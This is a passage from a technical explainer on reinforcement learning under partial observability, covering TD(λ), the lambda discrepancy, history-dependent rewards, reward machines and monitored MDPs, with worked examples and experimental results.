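The term in brackets is the *TD error*, the difference between a new estimate of the return, r + γV(o′), and the old one. Using one estimate, here V(o′), to compute another is called *bootstrapping*. In an MDP, bootstrapping leads to the true values, which satisfy the Bellman equation.

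With aliasing, we first need to define the true value of an observation. Singh and colleagues use the average value of the states behind it:

V(o) = Σₛ P(s | o) V(s)

Here P(s | o) is the long-run fraction of visits to o on which the state is s. They prove that TD(0) still converges, but in general to the solution of a different equation:

V(o) = Σₛ P(s | o) [ R(s) + γ Σₒ′ P(o′ | s) V(o′) ]

R(s) is the expected reward in s under the policy, and P(o′ | s) is the probability that o′ comes next. The first equation uses the value of the actual state, which reflects where that state leads. The second uses only the value of the next observation, which is an average over all the states that produce that observation.

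In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) call the problem that TD(0) solves the *effective MDP*. This MDP treats observations as states, as if the environment redrew the hidden state at every step from those that fit the current observation.

An example adapted from Singh and colleagues shows the difference. Half of all episodes start with observation X and half with Y. Both lead, with no reward, to one of two states that the agent observes as Z. The episode then ends with a reward of 2 if the agent came from X and 0 if it came from Y.

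Since half of the visits to Z end with a reward of 2, V(Z) is 1. TD(0) then gives X and Y the same value, γV(Z) = 0.9. The *Monte Carlo* method instead averages the full returns that follow each observation, which gives the true values of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for X and 0 for Y.

More data would not correct the TD(0) estimates, because they converge to 0.9. The aliasing at Z can also distort decisions the agent makes before reaching Z. If the agent could choose between X and Y at the start of each episode, these estimates would give it no reason to prefer X, even though it can tell the two observations apart.

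### Why the policy followed in training matters

*Q-learning* estimates the value of each action as well as each observation:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Because of the maximum, Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, whatever it actually does. In an MDP, Q-learning therefore converges to the optimal values even if the agent behaves almost at random during training, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

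With aliasing, this independence disappears. Singh and colleagues prove that if the agent follows a fixed policy that gives every action some probability, Q-learning converges to the solution of

Q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o, a) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₒ′ P(o′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′) ].

The weights P(s | o, a) depend on where the training policy takes the agent, so two training policies can produce different values and different recommended actions.

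We can calculate the effect in the two-state problem from the previous section, where the agent earns 1 for switching states and loses 1 for staying. Action A always leads to state 1a and action B to state 1b. If the agent takes A with probability p during training, it therefore spends a fraction p of its time in 1a. The average immediate reward is 1 − 2p for A and 2p − 1 for B. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning gives:

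| Probability of A in training | Q(A) | Q(B) | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 8 | B |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 0.1 | 8 | 6.4 | A |

An agent that mostly takes A is mostly in 1a, where B earns a reward. Q-learning estimates B's value as 8, as though B would keep earning 0.8 at every step. But always taking B returns −8 at best, as calculated earlier. If the agent switches to B and keeps training, it is then mostly in 1b and the estimates favor A, so its policy can swing back and forth between the two actions.

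Averaging full returns gives accurate values for the training policy, but the values still depend on that policy. When the agent takes A with probability 0.9, the expected return is −3.7 after taking B once and −6.7 after taking A once. B therefore has the higher value, even though always taking B is a bad policy. Another problem is that Q-learning is designed to find a deterministic policy, while the best memoryless policy for this problem chooses A and B with equal probability.

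### Looking further ahead

TD(0) uses one real reward before it relies on an estimate, and Monte Carlo uses all of them. TD(λ) covers the range between the two, with λ from 0 to 1. Let Gₙ be the *n-step return*, which adds up n real rewards and then uses the estimated value of the observation reached:

Gₙ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(oₙ)

If the episode ends sooner, Gₙ is simply the full return. TD(λ) moves V(o₀) towards a weighted average of these returns:

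G^λ = (1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …)

In the example, the one-step return from X is γV(Z) = γ. Every longer return includes the real payoff and equals 2γ. The one-step return has weight 1 − λ, and the others have a total weight of λ, so

V(X) = (1 − λ)γ + λ · 2γ = γ(1 + λ).

From Y, the longer returns are all 0, so

V(Y) = (1 − λ)γ = γ(1 − λ).

With λ = 0, the values of X and Y are both 0.9. With λ = 0.5, they are 1.35 and 0.45, and with λ = 1 they reach the true values of 1.8 and 0. Any λ above 0 ranks X above Y here, but only λ = 1 gives the right values.

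Raising λ makes value estimates noisier, because a full return includes the random variation in every later reward. The learner then needs more episodes to average out the noise. A lower λ reduces this noise but relies more on values that aliasing may have corrupted.

A learner can apply TD(λ) during an episode by keeping an *eligibility trace* for each observation, a number that measures how recently the agent saw it. The learner sets the trace to 1 when the observation occurs and multiplies it by γλ at each later step. Whenever a TD error arises, the learner changes every value in proportion to its trace.

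Suppose α = 0.1, λ = 0.9 and all values start at 0. In the first episode, the agent goes from X to Z and receives 2. The TD error at the end is 2, so V(Z) rises to 0.2. The trace of X has shrunk to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so V(X) rises to 0.162. With TD(0), V(X) would still be 0.

In the second episode, the agent starts at Y. When it reaches Z, V(Y) rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, which is undeserved credit for the reward that followed X. The agent then receives no reward, so the TD error is −0.2. The trace of Y passes most of this error back, reducing V(Y) to 0.0018. With TD(0), V(Y) would have stayed at 0.018.

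The traces belong to the learning algorithm, so the policy itself remains memoryless.

### How well traces work in practice

Loch and Singh used traces to find the memoryless policies whose scores appeared in the previous section. Their algorithm, Sarsa(λ), resembles Q-learning but bootstraps from the action the agent takes next rather than the one with the highest estimated value. It treats each observation as a state and keeps a trace for each observation-action pair. The agent took random actions 20% of the time at first, and this rate fell to zero by the 200,000th action.

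They compared the results with the best possible memoryless policies where they could, but the office had too many policies to check. They tried all 4,096 deterministic policies for the 11-state grid and all 243 for the shuttle, and confirmed that Sarsa(λ) had found the best one in each case. On Sutton's grid, Sarsa(λ)'s total of 416 steps matched the optimum that Littman had found with a much slower search.

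Settings of λ between 0.8 and 0.975 worked best. This surprised Loch and Singh a little, because earlier work had recommended full returns for problems with hidden states.

The same algorithm can learn policies with a short memory if the learner treats the last two or three observations as one. In the two problems where the lack of memory had cost the most, this recovered nearly all of the loss. The table gives average reward per step:

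| Problem | Current observation | One past observation added | Two past observations added | Best earlier method with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 11 states | 0.024 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.12 |
| Space shuttle | 1.02 | 1.37 | 1.804 | 1.809 |

On the grid, Sarsa(λ) took less than a minute of computing time to learn its policy with one past observation. The belief-based method that scored 0.12 took 42 minutes, and another that scored 0.111 took 12 hours.

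These experiments didn't establish whether the traces were necessary. Loch tested this in *The effect of eligibility traces on finding optimal memoryless policies* by cutting the traces off after a fixed number of steps. A one-step trace covers only the current observation and action, which makes the algorithm Sarsa(0). A two-step trace also covers the previous observation and action.

With one-step traces, the algorithm failed on three of the four problems. On Sutton's grid, the agent reached the goal only from cells within seven steps of it. In the office, it reached the goal in 51% of runs, compared with 77% for the best memoryless policy. In the shuttle problem, it never reached the goal. It learned the best policy only on the 11-state grid. With two-step traces, the algorithm matched the best known memoryless policy on all four problems.

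Loch expected some problems to need much longer traces but tried and failed to construct one. A small change to the X, Y, Z example produces one. Suppose another observation, W, comes between the start and Z in every episode. A two-step trace at X covers only the moves to W and Z, neither of which has a reward, and relies on V(Z) for the rest. X and Y both get γ²V(Z) = 0.81, although their true values are 1.62 and 0. A three-step trace would separate them because it would include the reward that follows Z.

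Loch and Singh had suggested a general explanation that fits this case. Traces help when they extend past the ambiguous observations to something that shows whether an action was good. The λ a learner needs therefore depends on how long that gap is, and the gap was evidently short in Loch's four problems.

### A good policy that learning misses

Aliasing can limit how well the best memoryless policy performs, and it can also keep an agent from learning that policy. In most problems these two losses are hard to separate, because nobody knows the best memoryless policy. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculates both exactly for one control problem. The agent tries to keep a moving quantity near zero by pushing it up or down, while a changing force that the agent can't observe also pushes it. The penalty at each moment is the square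 of the quantity plus the square of the agent's push.

The memoryless policies in this problem differ only in their *gain*, which is how hard the agent pushes back per unit of deviation. With the best gain, 1.65, the cost is only 10.4% higher than that of an optimal controller that uses past observations to estimate the hidden force, so the lack of memory alone worsens performance only slightly.

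The learner is an *actor-critic* method, in which a critic estimates values by TD(0) and an actor uses those estimates to improve the policy. The method's average update is zero only at a gain of 24.8, where the cost is 35% higher than under the best memoryless policy. Gözel doesn't prove that training would end at that gain, but six runs that started from the best gain all moved away from it, reaching about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

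The critic can represent the true values exactly, but it still overestimates the future penalty for a large deviation. In the long run, the hidden force restores, on average, as much movement as the agent's pushes remove, so a large deviation looks almost permanent from one step to the next. At the best gain, the critic's estimate of how sharply penalties rise with deviation is 16.7, while the true figure is 1.11. As a result, the actor pushes much too hard.

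Raising λ repairs the error, but mostly when λ is close to 1. The extra cost is still about a third at λ = 0.9, falls to half its original value at 0.985, and is only about 1.5% at 0.99 and 0.1% at 0.999. No single setting is safe for every problem. At λ = 0.97, the extra cost is 29.6% in the standard version but only 3.9% if the hidden force changes twice as fast. As a rough rule, the learner has to look ahead two or three times as long as the hidden force typically persists.

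Gözel also trained neural networks on the same problem with *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. Some networks received only the latest observation and others the last 32, which contain enough information to estimate the hidden force. The median costs over five runs were:

| Setting of λ | Latest observation | Last 32 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.318 | 0.317 |
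| 0.99 | 0.234 | 0.227 |

The best memoryless policy has a cost of 0.220. Changing λ made a large difference, but adding past observations made almost none. The networks did not learn to use these observations, even though they would have allowed a policy better than any memoryless one. This may depend on implementation details, because networks with past observations did reach the cost of the best memoryless policy at λ = 0.9 in an earlier version of the software, with shorter training. In Loch and Singh's results, by contrast, one or two past observations helped a great deal. Their learner kept a separate value for each short sequence of observations and used λ = 0.9, which was high enough for their problems.

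### Comparing two estimates to detect hidden states

The errors of TD(λ) can themselves be useful. In an MDP, every setting of λ leads to the same values, so if two settings lead to different values, the observations must be leaving something out. Allen and colleagues call the difference the *lambda discrepancy*. For a given policy, it is

Λ = ‖ Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂ ‖,

where Q^λ is the set of action values to which TD(λ) converges. The bars stand for a single measure of the overall difference, such as the root mean square over observations and actions, weighted by how often they occur. In the X, Y, Z example, the values of X and Y each differ by γ|λ₁ − λ₂|, which is 0.9 for settings of 0 and 1, and the value of Z doesn't differ at all. A learner can estimate the discrepancy from experience, without knowing what the hidden states are or how many there are.

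Allen and colleagues derive a formula for Q^λ that explains the difference. TD(λ) computes values as if, after each step, the true hidden state carried over with probability λ and was otherwise replaced by a random state that fits the same observation. An agent that came from X would then keep its payoff of 2 with probability λ and get the average payoff of 1 with probability 1 − λ, which again gives γ(1 + λ).

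A non-zero discrepancy between exact values proves that some observation comes from more than one state. In *Detecting partial observability in decision processes and improving value with memory*, Scott proposes that such a discrepancy also shows that memory could raise the return. The X, Y, Z example is an exception if the agent has no choices to make, because memory would improve its predictions at Z without changing its return.

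A zero discrepancy is harder to interpret, because it can arise in four ways:

- Each observation may come from only one state, so nothing is hidden.
- The aliasing may be harmless. If the environment always enters the states that look alike in the same proportions, whatever happened before, then replacing one with another at random changes nothing. The problem is equivalent to an MDP, and memory would not help.
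- The policy may hide the difference by coincidence.
- Rewards may cancel out so exactly that the discrepancy is zero for every policy, even though memory would help.

Scott gives an example in which full returns and TD(0) can agree by coincidence, even though the agent confuses two rooms. The agent passes through a red room, a blue room and another red room, choosing an upper or lower exit each time. The lower exit gives a reward of 1 in the first red room, and the upper exit gives a reward of 1 in the second. With γ = 0.5, if the agent always goes up, the blue room's value is 0.5 when estimated from full returns and 0.125 when estimated by TD(0). But if the agent goes up in red rooms with probability 4/7, both red rooms have a value of exactly 4/7, so confusing them doesn't affect the estimates and the two methods agree. One bit of memory, recording whether the last room was blue, would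 let the agent collect both rewards.

Allen and colleagues prove that if any memoryless policy has a non-zero discrepancy, almost all of them do. This is because the discrepancy is an *analytic* function of the policy's probabilities, a strong form of smoothness, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. A policy chosen at random will therefore almost certainly have a non-zero discrepancy, although it may be too small to measure with limited data.

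In the Parity Check problem, rewards cancel out for every memoryless policy. The agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then a white junction where it must go up or down. Up is correct after red and pink or after blue and cyan, and down is correct otherwise. All four combinations are equally likely. A single colour gives no information about the correct choice, so every observation has an expected return of 0 at any setting of λ. An agent that remembered both colours could choose correctly every time.

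In this problem, slightly changing the probabilities of the starting states produces a discrepancy. Adding one bit of memory that changes at random, with probabilities that depend on what the agent sees and does, also produces one, because the bit can carry some information about the first colour to the second. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest adding a little random memory as a further test when the discrepancy is zero. In a true MDP, the discrepancy would stay at zero.

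### Training memory to reduce the discrepancy

The discrepancy can also guide what an agent remembers. If the policy and the value estimates use a memory as well as the current observation, a memory that separates the relevant hidden states reduces the discrepancy to zero. Allen and colleagues first tested this on small standard problems, including the tiger and the shuttle, where they could calculate the discrepancy exactly. They generated 100 random policies, picked the one with the largest discrepancy and adjusted a small memory to reduce that discrepancy. They then trained a new policy that could use the memory. Policies with memory achieved higher returns than those without it. On Parity Check, where memoryless training did no better than random choice, returns improved once the researchers started from a random memory.

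For larger problems, the method uses PPO with a recurrent network. The network's hidden state feeds two value estimates, each trained with a different setting of λ. Training adds a penalty on the squared difference between them to the usual objectives. Each estimate is also trained to predict its own returns, which discourages the network from reducing the penalty by making both estimates constant.

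The four test problems were a version of Battleship in which the agent sees only whether its last shot hit, a Pac-Man game with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover uses an unreliable sensor to find out which rocks are worth collecting. Over 30 runs per problem, agents with the penalty learned faster and finished with higher returns than both memoryless agents and ordinary recurrent ones. In the larger RockSample, agents with the penalty learned to collect good rocks, while the others learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. The penalty made no difference on the small problems, because the ordinary recurrent agents were already close to optimal.

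The search for the best settings included agents with two value estimates and no penalty, and these never performed best, so a second estimate alone doesn't explain the benefit. The best settings of λ were usually far apart, such as 0.1 and 0.95, as the theory suggests. But the theory concerns converged values, while the penalty compares estimates that are still changing. Allen and colleagues leave open why the penalty works so well in practice.

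*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) later covered a wider range of problems, including mazes and robots controlled using only camera images. It tested recurrent PPO with and without the penalty, along with a network that uses a window of past inputs. All three did better than agents that used only the current observation, and worse than agents that received more information about the state.

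## Rewards that depend on past events

In most of the problems so far, memory helped because part of the present state was hidden. An agent that could see which door the tiger was behind would not need to remember any sounds. Other tasks require memory even if the agent sees the entire present state, because their rewards depend on earlier events. Examples are "fetch coffee, then go to the office" and the corridor with a return trip.

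### Hidden states and goals about the past

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes a task in a small apartment that combines both difficulties. The agent sees only which of four areas it is in. It has to pick up a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. If it sits down before visiting the toilet, the episode ends without reward.

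The agent can open the door only if it has the key. Wu and colleagues call this a *transition dependency*. Visiting the toilet changes only whether sitting on the sofa earns a reward, which they call a *reward dependency*. A better sensor could show the agent that it has the key, but no sensor pointed at the apartment could show that it has visited the toilet, so something has to record the visit.

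A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, R(s, a). A *history-dependent reward* may depend on all states and actions so far, r(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ). *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines a setting in which the environment's transitions are still Markovian, but both the reward and the end of the episode may depend on the history. One signal indicates whether the episode is over, and another indicates whether the agent has achieved the goal.

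Adding a record of the relevant events to the state turns a history-dependent reward into a Markov one. The agent benefits only if it can see that record or keep one of its own. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example in which every observation is the same and an episode lasts three actions. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and 0 otherwise. As with the combination lock above, every deterministic memoryless policy earns nothing. The best random one succeeds in one episode out of 27 on average. If the observation also includes the agent's last action, a memoryless policy can succeed every time.

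### Why scoring single observations can fail

A designer might hope to avoid history-dependent rewards by choosing the right score for each observation. The coffee task shows that this can be impossible. Let C be the coffee machine and F the office, and suppose that nothing the agent sees shows whether it has coffee. An episode consists of two visits, and the designer wants C-F to have a higher return than any other order. With a score r for each observation and a discount factor γ, the returns are:

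| Visits | Return |
|---|---|
| C-F | r(C) + γr(F) |
| F-C | r(F) + γr(C) |
| C-C | r(C) + γr(C) |
| F-F | r(F) + γr(F) |

For C-F to beat F-C, (1 − γ)(r(C) − r(F)) must be positive, which requires r(C) > r(F). For C-F to beat C-C, γr(F) must be greater than γr(C), which requires r(F) > r(C). These conditions can't both hold. If γ = 1, C-F ties with F-C, and if γ = 0, it ties with C-C. So there is no score for single observations under which C-F ranks first, whatever the discount.

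With the obvious rewards of 0 for the coffee machine and 1 for the office, and γ = 0.9, C-F returns 0.9 and F-F returns 1.9. An agent that maximises this reward therefore goes straight to the office and stays there. Even an agent that remembers everything would skip the coffee, because the fault is in the reward.

### Which tasks a Markov reward can express

The coffee task is relevant to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward may depend on.

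If the goal is for the agent to follow one particular deterministic memoryless policy, a Markov reward is always enough. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by setting the reward to 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider richer goals. A task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They prove that for each of these types, there is some environment and some task that no Markov reward can express. Their result rests on six assumptions:

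- The reward is Markov and deterministic.
- The policies are deterministic.
- The environment is finite and its state is fully observed.
- The discount factor comes with the environment.
- Only the final ranking matters, not how easily an agent learns from the reward.
- A reward expresses a task if the returns from the starting state rank the policies or trajectories as the task requires.

Some tasks remain inexpressible even if the designer may choose the discount factor as well. (Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of policies. That is too strong. With one state and two actions, a Markov reward can express every possible set.)

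In one of their examples, an agent alternates between two rooms regardless of its actions, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The task is to use different colours in the two rooms, in either arrangement. Let x(c) be the total discounted reward from pressing colour c in the first room, and y(c) the total from pressing it in the second. The two acceptable policies return x(red) + y(blue) and x(blue) + y(red). The two unacceptable ones return x(red) + y(red) and x(blue) + y(blue). Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both return more than the unacceptable ones.

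Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The right move depends on the direction of the previous one, which the position doesn't record. If the state included that direction, a reward for repeating it would be enough.

Some tasks that don't involve the past also can't be expressed as rewards. For example, a task may distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward function can separate them, because both always earn the same reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) consider such failures a weakness of defining goals by behaviour, since the failures depend on outcomes that can't occur.

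Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time, or reports that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares each policy with those that differ from it in a single action, and solves a system of linear constraints on the reward. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Some tasks were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and their share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. A task may also be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't know the environment.

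Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over histories of observations and actions, including gambles between histories. They start with four standard axioms of rational choice. The agent or designer can compare any two options, and the preferences contain no cycles. Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. If one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is equally good.

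Under these axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and a history-dependent reward always exists. The reward for the latest step is the amount by which that step raised the utility. If a delivery has a utility of 1, the agent receives 1 when it arrives at the office with coffee and 0 at every other step. But computing such a reward may require remembering the entire history.

For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. If the same event t comes before two histories A and B, the preference between them must keep its direction, and its strength must be multiplied by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. So an earlier event can't create a preference where there was none. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms together are necessary and sufficient, and have formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

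Their discount factor may vary from step to step, and the coffee proof does not hold in that case. Let r(C) = 1 and r(F) = 2, with a discount of 0.9 after C and 0 after F. Then C-F returns 2.8, F-C and F-F return 2, and C-C returns 1.9, so the correct order has the highest return. The proof does hold if the ranking also covers shorter histories. A single visit to either the office or the machine delivers no coffee, so the two should rank equally and r(F) must equal r(C). But then C-F and C-C have the same return under any discounts. The coffee task violates the fifth axiom because an earlier visit to C makes F better than C.

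The same argument rules out rewards for single moves if a hall separates the coffee machine from the office, because the last move then goes from the hall into the office whether or not the agent has coffee.

Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that every sensible goal meets the first four axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they exclude goals with values that people can't compare or measure on one scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for three classes of task that often cause trouble: those with several objectives, those that involve an attitude to risk, and *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might have to always be able to return to its charger. Keeping a record of the past, which solves the coffee task, doesn't by itself help with an attitude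 to risk or values that people can't compare.

### How a reward machine works

A *reward machine* is a small device that keeps just enough of the history to compute the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, illustrate it with a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine has a finite set U of states, separate from the states of the environment. State u₀ means that the robot has no coffee yet, and u₁ means that it has some. A *labelling function* reports which relevant events have just occurred, and the machine follows these rules:

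| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Reaches the coffee machine | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| u₁ | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

At each time step, the robot takes an action a and the environment moves from s to s′. The labelling function L(s, a, s′) gives the events, and the machine uses them to look up its next state u′ and the reward. If the robot enters the office while the machine is in u₀, the machine stays in u₀ and the reward is 0. The same move while the machine is in u₁ gives a reward of 1.

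The environment and the machine together form a larger environment, their *product*, with states (s, u). If δ(u, L) is the machine's next state, the transition probabilities are

T((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = T(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, so the product is an ordinary MDP. The guarantee for MDPs therefore means that some deterministic memoryless policy π(a | s, u) is optimal. In a hall between the coffee machine and the office, the policy can send the robot towards the coffee in u₀ and towards the office in u₁. A building with 100 positions becomes an MDP with 200 pairs, plus the end states.

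The machine keeps track of the task, so the policy doesn't need its own memory of it, provided the policy observes u. If a designer used the machine only to compute the training reward, a memoryless policy would still have to treat the hall the same way before and after fetching coffee. And if the robot's sensors leave out part of s, observing u doesn't supply the missing part.

A learner that knows the machine's rules can also learn faster. When the robot walks into the office without coffee, the learner can work out what would have happened in u₁, where the same step earns a reward of 1, so it starts to learn the way to the office before the robot has found any coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra experiences still converges to an optimal policy in the product.

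A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can count visits to a room only up to a fixed limit. An ordinary reward machine also always gives the same reward for the same sequence of events. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the design to noisy rewards, using the example of an agent that carries gold or platinum to a market.

### Learning the machine from experience

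If nobody supplies the reward machine, the agent has to infer one. Choosing the smallest machine that predicts every reward can produce one with no useful memory under partial observability. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms off a hallway, where the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1.

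A machine with one state predicts the reward exactly, because eating a cookie is a visible event, but it doesn't record whether the agent has pressed the button or which room it has found empty. A machine with four states can record that there is no cookie, that there is a cookie but its room is unknown, or which of the two rooms it is in. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine *perfect* if its state and the current observation predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. An optimal policy that uses a perfect machine is also optimal for the original POMDP. A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs.

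Their method first lets the agent act at random for 200,000 steps. It then searches for a machine with at most ten states that leaves as few possibilities as it can for the next event. If an event later occurs that the machine had ruled out, the method searches again.

In the cookie task, the new method's median run reached the optimal policy, and it came close in a task where a sign shows which symbol to visit. Three standard algorithms with recurrent networks made little progress on these tasks or on a third one with two keys. The recurrent networks had one advantage in the comparison, because the researchers plotted those networks' best results from 30 runs. The new method depends on people to choose which events to detect, and it can miss a hidden change that affects only probabilities, such as when a button switches off a force pulling the agent downwards.

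Wu and colleagues separate the two dependencies in their apartment example. They first infer a *transition machine*, which predicts the next observation, and then a reward machine that can use the transition machine's state. The transition machine tracks the key, and the reward machine tracks the toilet. On a 4-by-4 grid, their method took 3.9 seconds, while two earlier methods took more than 5,000 seconds each. On a 5-by-5 grid, it took 56 seconds and the other two timed out.

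The separation also keeps the reward machine small. On a 25-by-25 grid with 1,000 recorded episodes, the method found a reward machine with 2 states. Without the transition machine, it found one with 218, because the reward machine also had to account for hidden changes in the environment. An ordinary Q-learning agent that observed the states of both machines converged to the optimal policy. So far, the method works only in deterministic environments, and someone must supply the labels. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the case where both the machine and the labels are unknown.

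### Reward models that score steps or whole trajectories

Designers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two trajectories people prefer, and then use its scores as the training reward. A common formula gives the probability that people prefer trajectory A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

Some models score each step separately and add up the scores, while others score the whole trajectory at once. The coffee task shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose people compare C-F with each of F-C, C-C and F-F, and always choose C-F.

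A model that adds up separate scores gives C-F and F-C the same total, so it gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If the office scores 2 points more than the coffee machine, the model gives C-F an 88% chance against C-C but only 12% against F-F. Different scores would change these two probabilities, but the two always sum to 100%. Across the three comparisons, the model therefore gives the choice people make an average probability of 50%, however much data it has. A model that scores the whole trajectory can give C-F 5 points and the others 0, which raises the probability to 99.3% in all three comparisons.

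A model can also score every step without scoring each one in isolation. If it reads everything up to that step, or carries a hidden state forward, it can give a high score for reaching the office only when the agent has already visited the coffee machine. Reward models for language models usually read the prompt along with the response, so their scores can depend on how one sentence relates to an earlier one.

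A single score for the whole trajectory doesn't show which step earned it. If the reward model can also score unfinished trajectories, the learner can use the change in score at each step as the reward, as in Bowling and colleagues' construction. Reaching the coffee machine then earns 0, and reaching the office earns 5 if the agent got the coffee first. However, the policy remains memoryless even when the reward model has memory.

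People's feedback may depend on more than the latest step. Abel and colleagues cite MacGlashan and others, who found that the rewards people give tend to depend on the learner's whole policy, not just its current state.

### When reward trains memory

A policy with a recurrent network can store past events, but it has to learn through training which ones to store. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested how the reward affects this learning. They trained five recurrent designs and a memoryless policy on three tasks, with ten runs for each combination. Some agents also received an exploration bonus, which is extra training reward for reaching unfamiliar observations.

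In the first task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so an agent can learn from its falls if it remembers them. The basic reward is 1 for reaching the goal. One alternative also pays for each step of progress along the path, and another pays small amounts for returning to familiar squares. The table gives success rates for three of the recurrent designs and the memoryless policy:

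| Policy | Goal reward only | With exploration bonus | With progress reward | With reward for familiar squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 31% | 3% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 75% | 7% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 67% | 2% |
| Memoryless | 6% | 0% | 5% | 1% |

The last two columns show that frequent reward isn't enough. Rewards for progress trained the networks to remember the path, while rewards for familiar squares trained them to stay where they were. The bonus led agents to explore, but only those that could remember what they found benefited much from it. The memoryless policy did worse with the bonus than without it.

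A small penalty for each step off the path reduced every design to 0% when there was no bonus, although the best possible policy was the same as before. The agents learned to stay on squares known to be safe until time ran out. Either of the two bonuses tested brought the better networks back up to between 55% and 59%, even though one bonus was less than a third the size of the penalty.

In the second task, an object near the start shows which way to turn at a distant junction. With a narrow view and no bonus for exploring, an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, did no better than chance. With the bonus, it looked for the object and succeeded 98% of the time. The memoryless policy never did better than chance, with or without the bonus.

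The third task depends entirely on past events. The agent sees ten symbols and then must reproduce them in reverse order. GRU and LSTM networks succeeded about 90% of the time, and the memoryless policy never succeeded. Rewarding the agent for each correct symbol instead of only at the end made almost no difference.

Malegaonkar and colleagues explain these results by what a reward machine for each task must store. In the path task, a machine with one state can compute the basic reward because the goal is visible. The reward is Markov, and the agent needs memory only for the hidden path, as in the cookie task. In the symbol task, any machine that computes the reward must store the whole sequence, so the reward is a direct test of the memory the agent needs.

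This explanation has firmer support for the symbol task than for the other two. The researchers prove a theorem that explains why the bonus had no effect on the symbol task, but their explanation for the path and junction tasks rests on the experiments. A network may also fail to learn to remember even when the reward tests memory. RetNet, one of the best designs on the path task, scored 0% on the symbol task.

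## Learning a reward function from incomplete observations

In the experiments so far, the learning algorithm received every reward, even if the policy did not. Outside a simulator, rewards often come from people or instruments that are only sometimes available. For example, a robot that waters house plants might learn from its owner's comments, but the owner is away at work during the day. Water spilled during that time still damages the floor, so it should count against the robot even though the learning algorithm receives no comment.

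### Rewards that count but stay hidden

A *monitored Markov decision process*, or Mon-MDP, describes this situation by adding a *monitor* to the environment. The monitor determines when rewards become visible. It has its own state, such as whether the owner is at home, and the agent may have special actions that affect it, such as asking for feedback. At each step, the environment generates an *environment reward* rᴱ, which the monitor either passes on or withholds. Monitoring can also have a price, which enters as a second reward, rᴹ, that is always visible. The agent has to maximise

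E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ) ],

and rᴱ counts in this sum whether or not anyone sees it.

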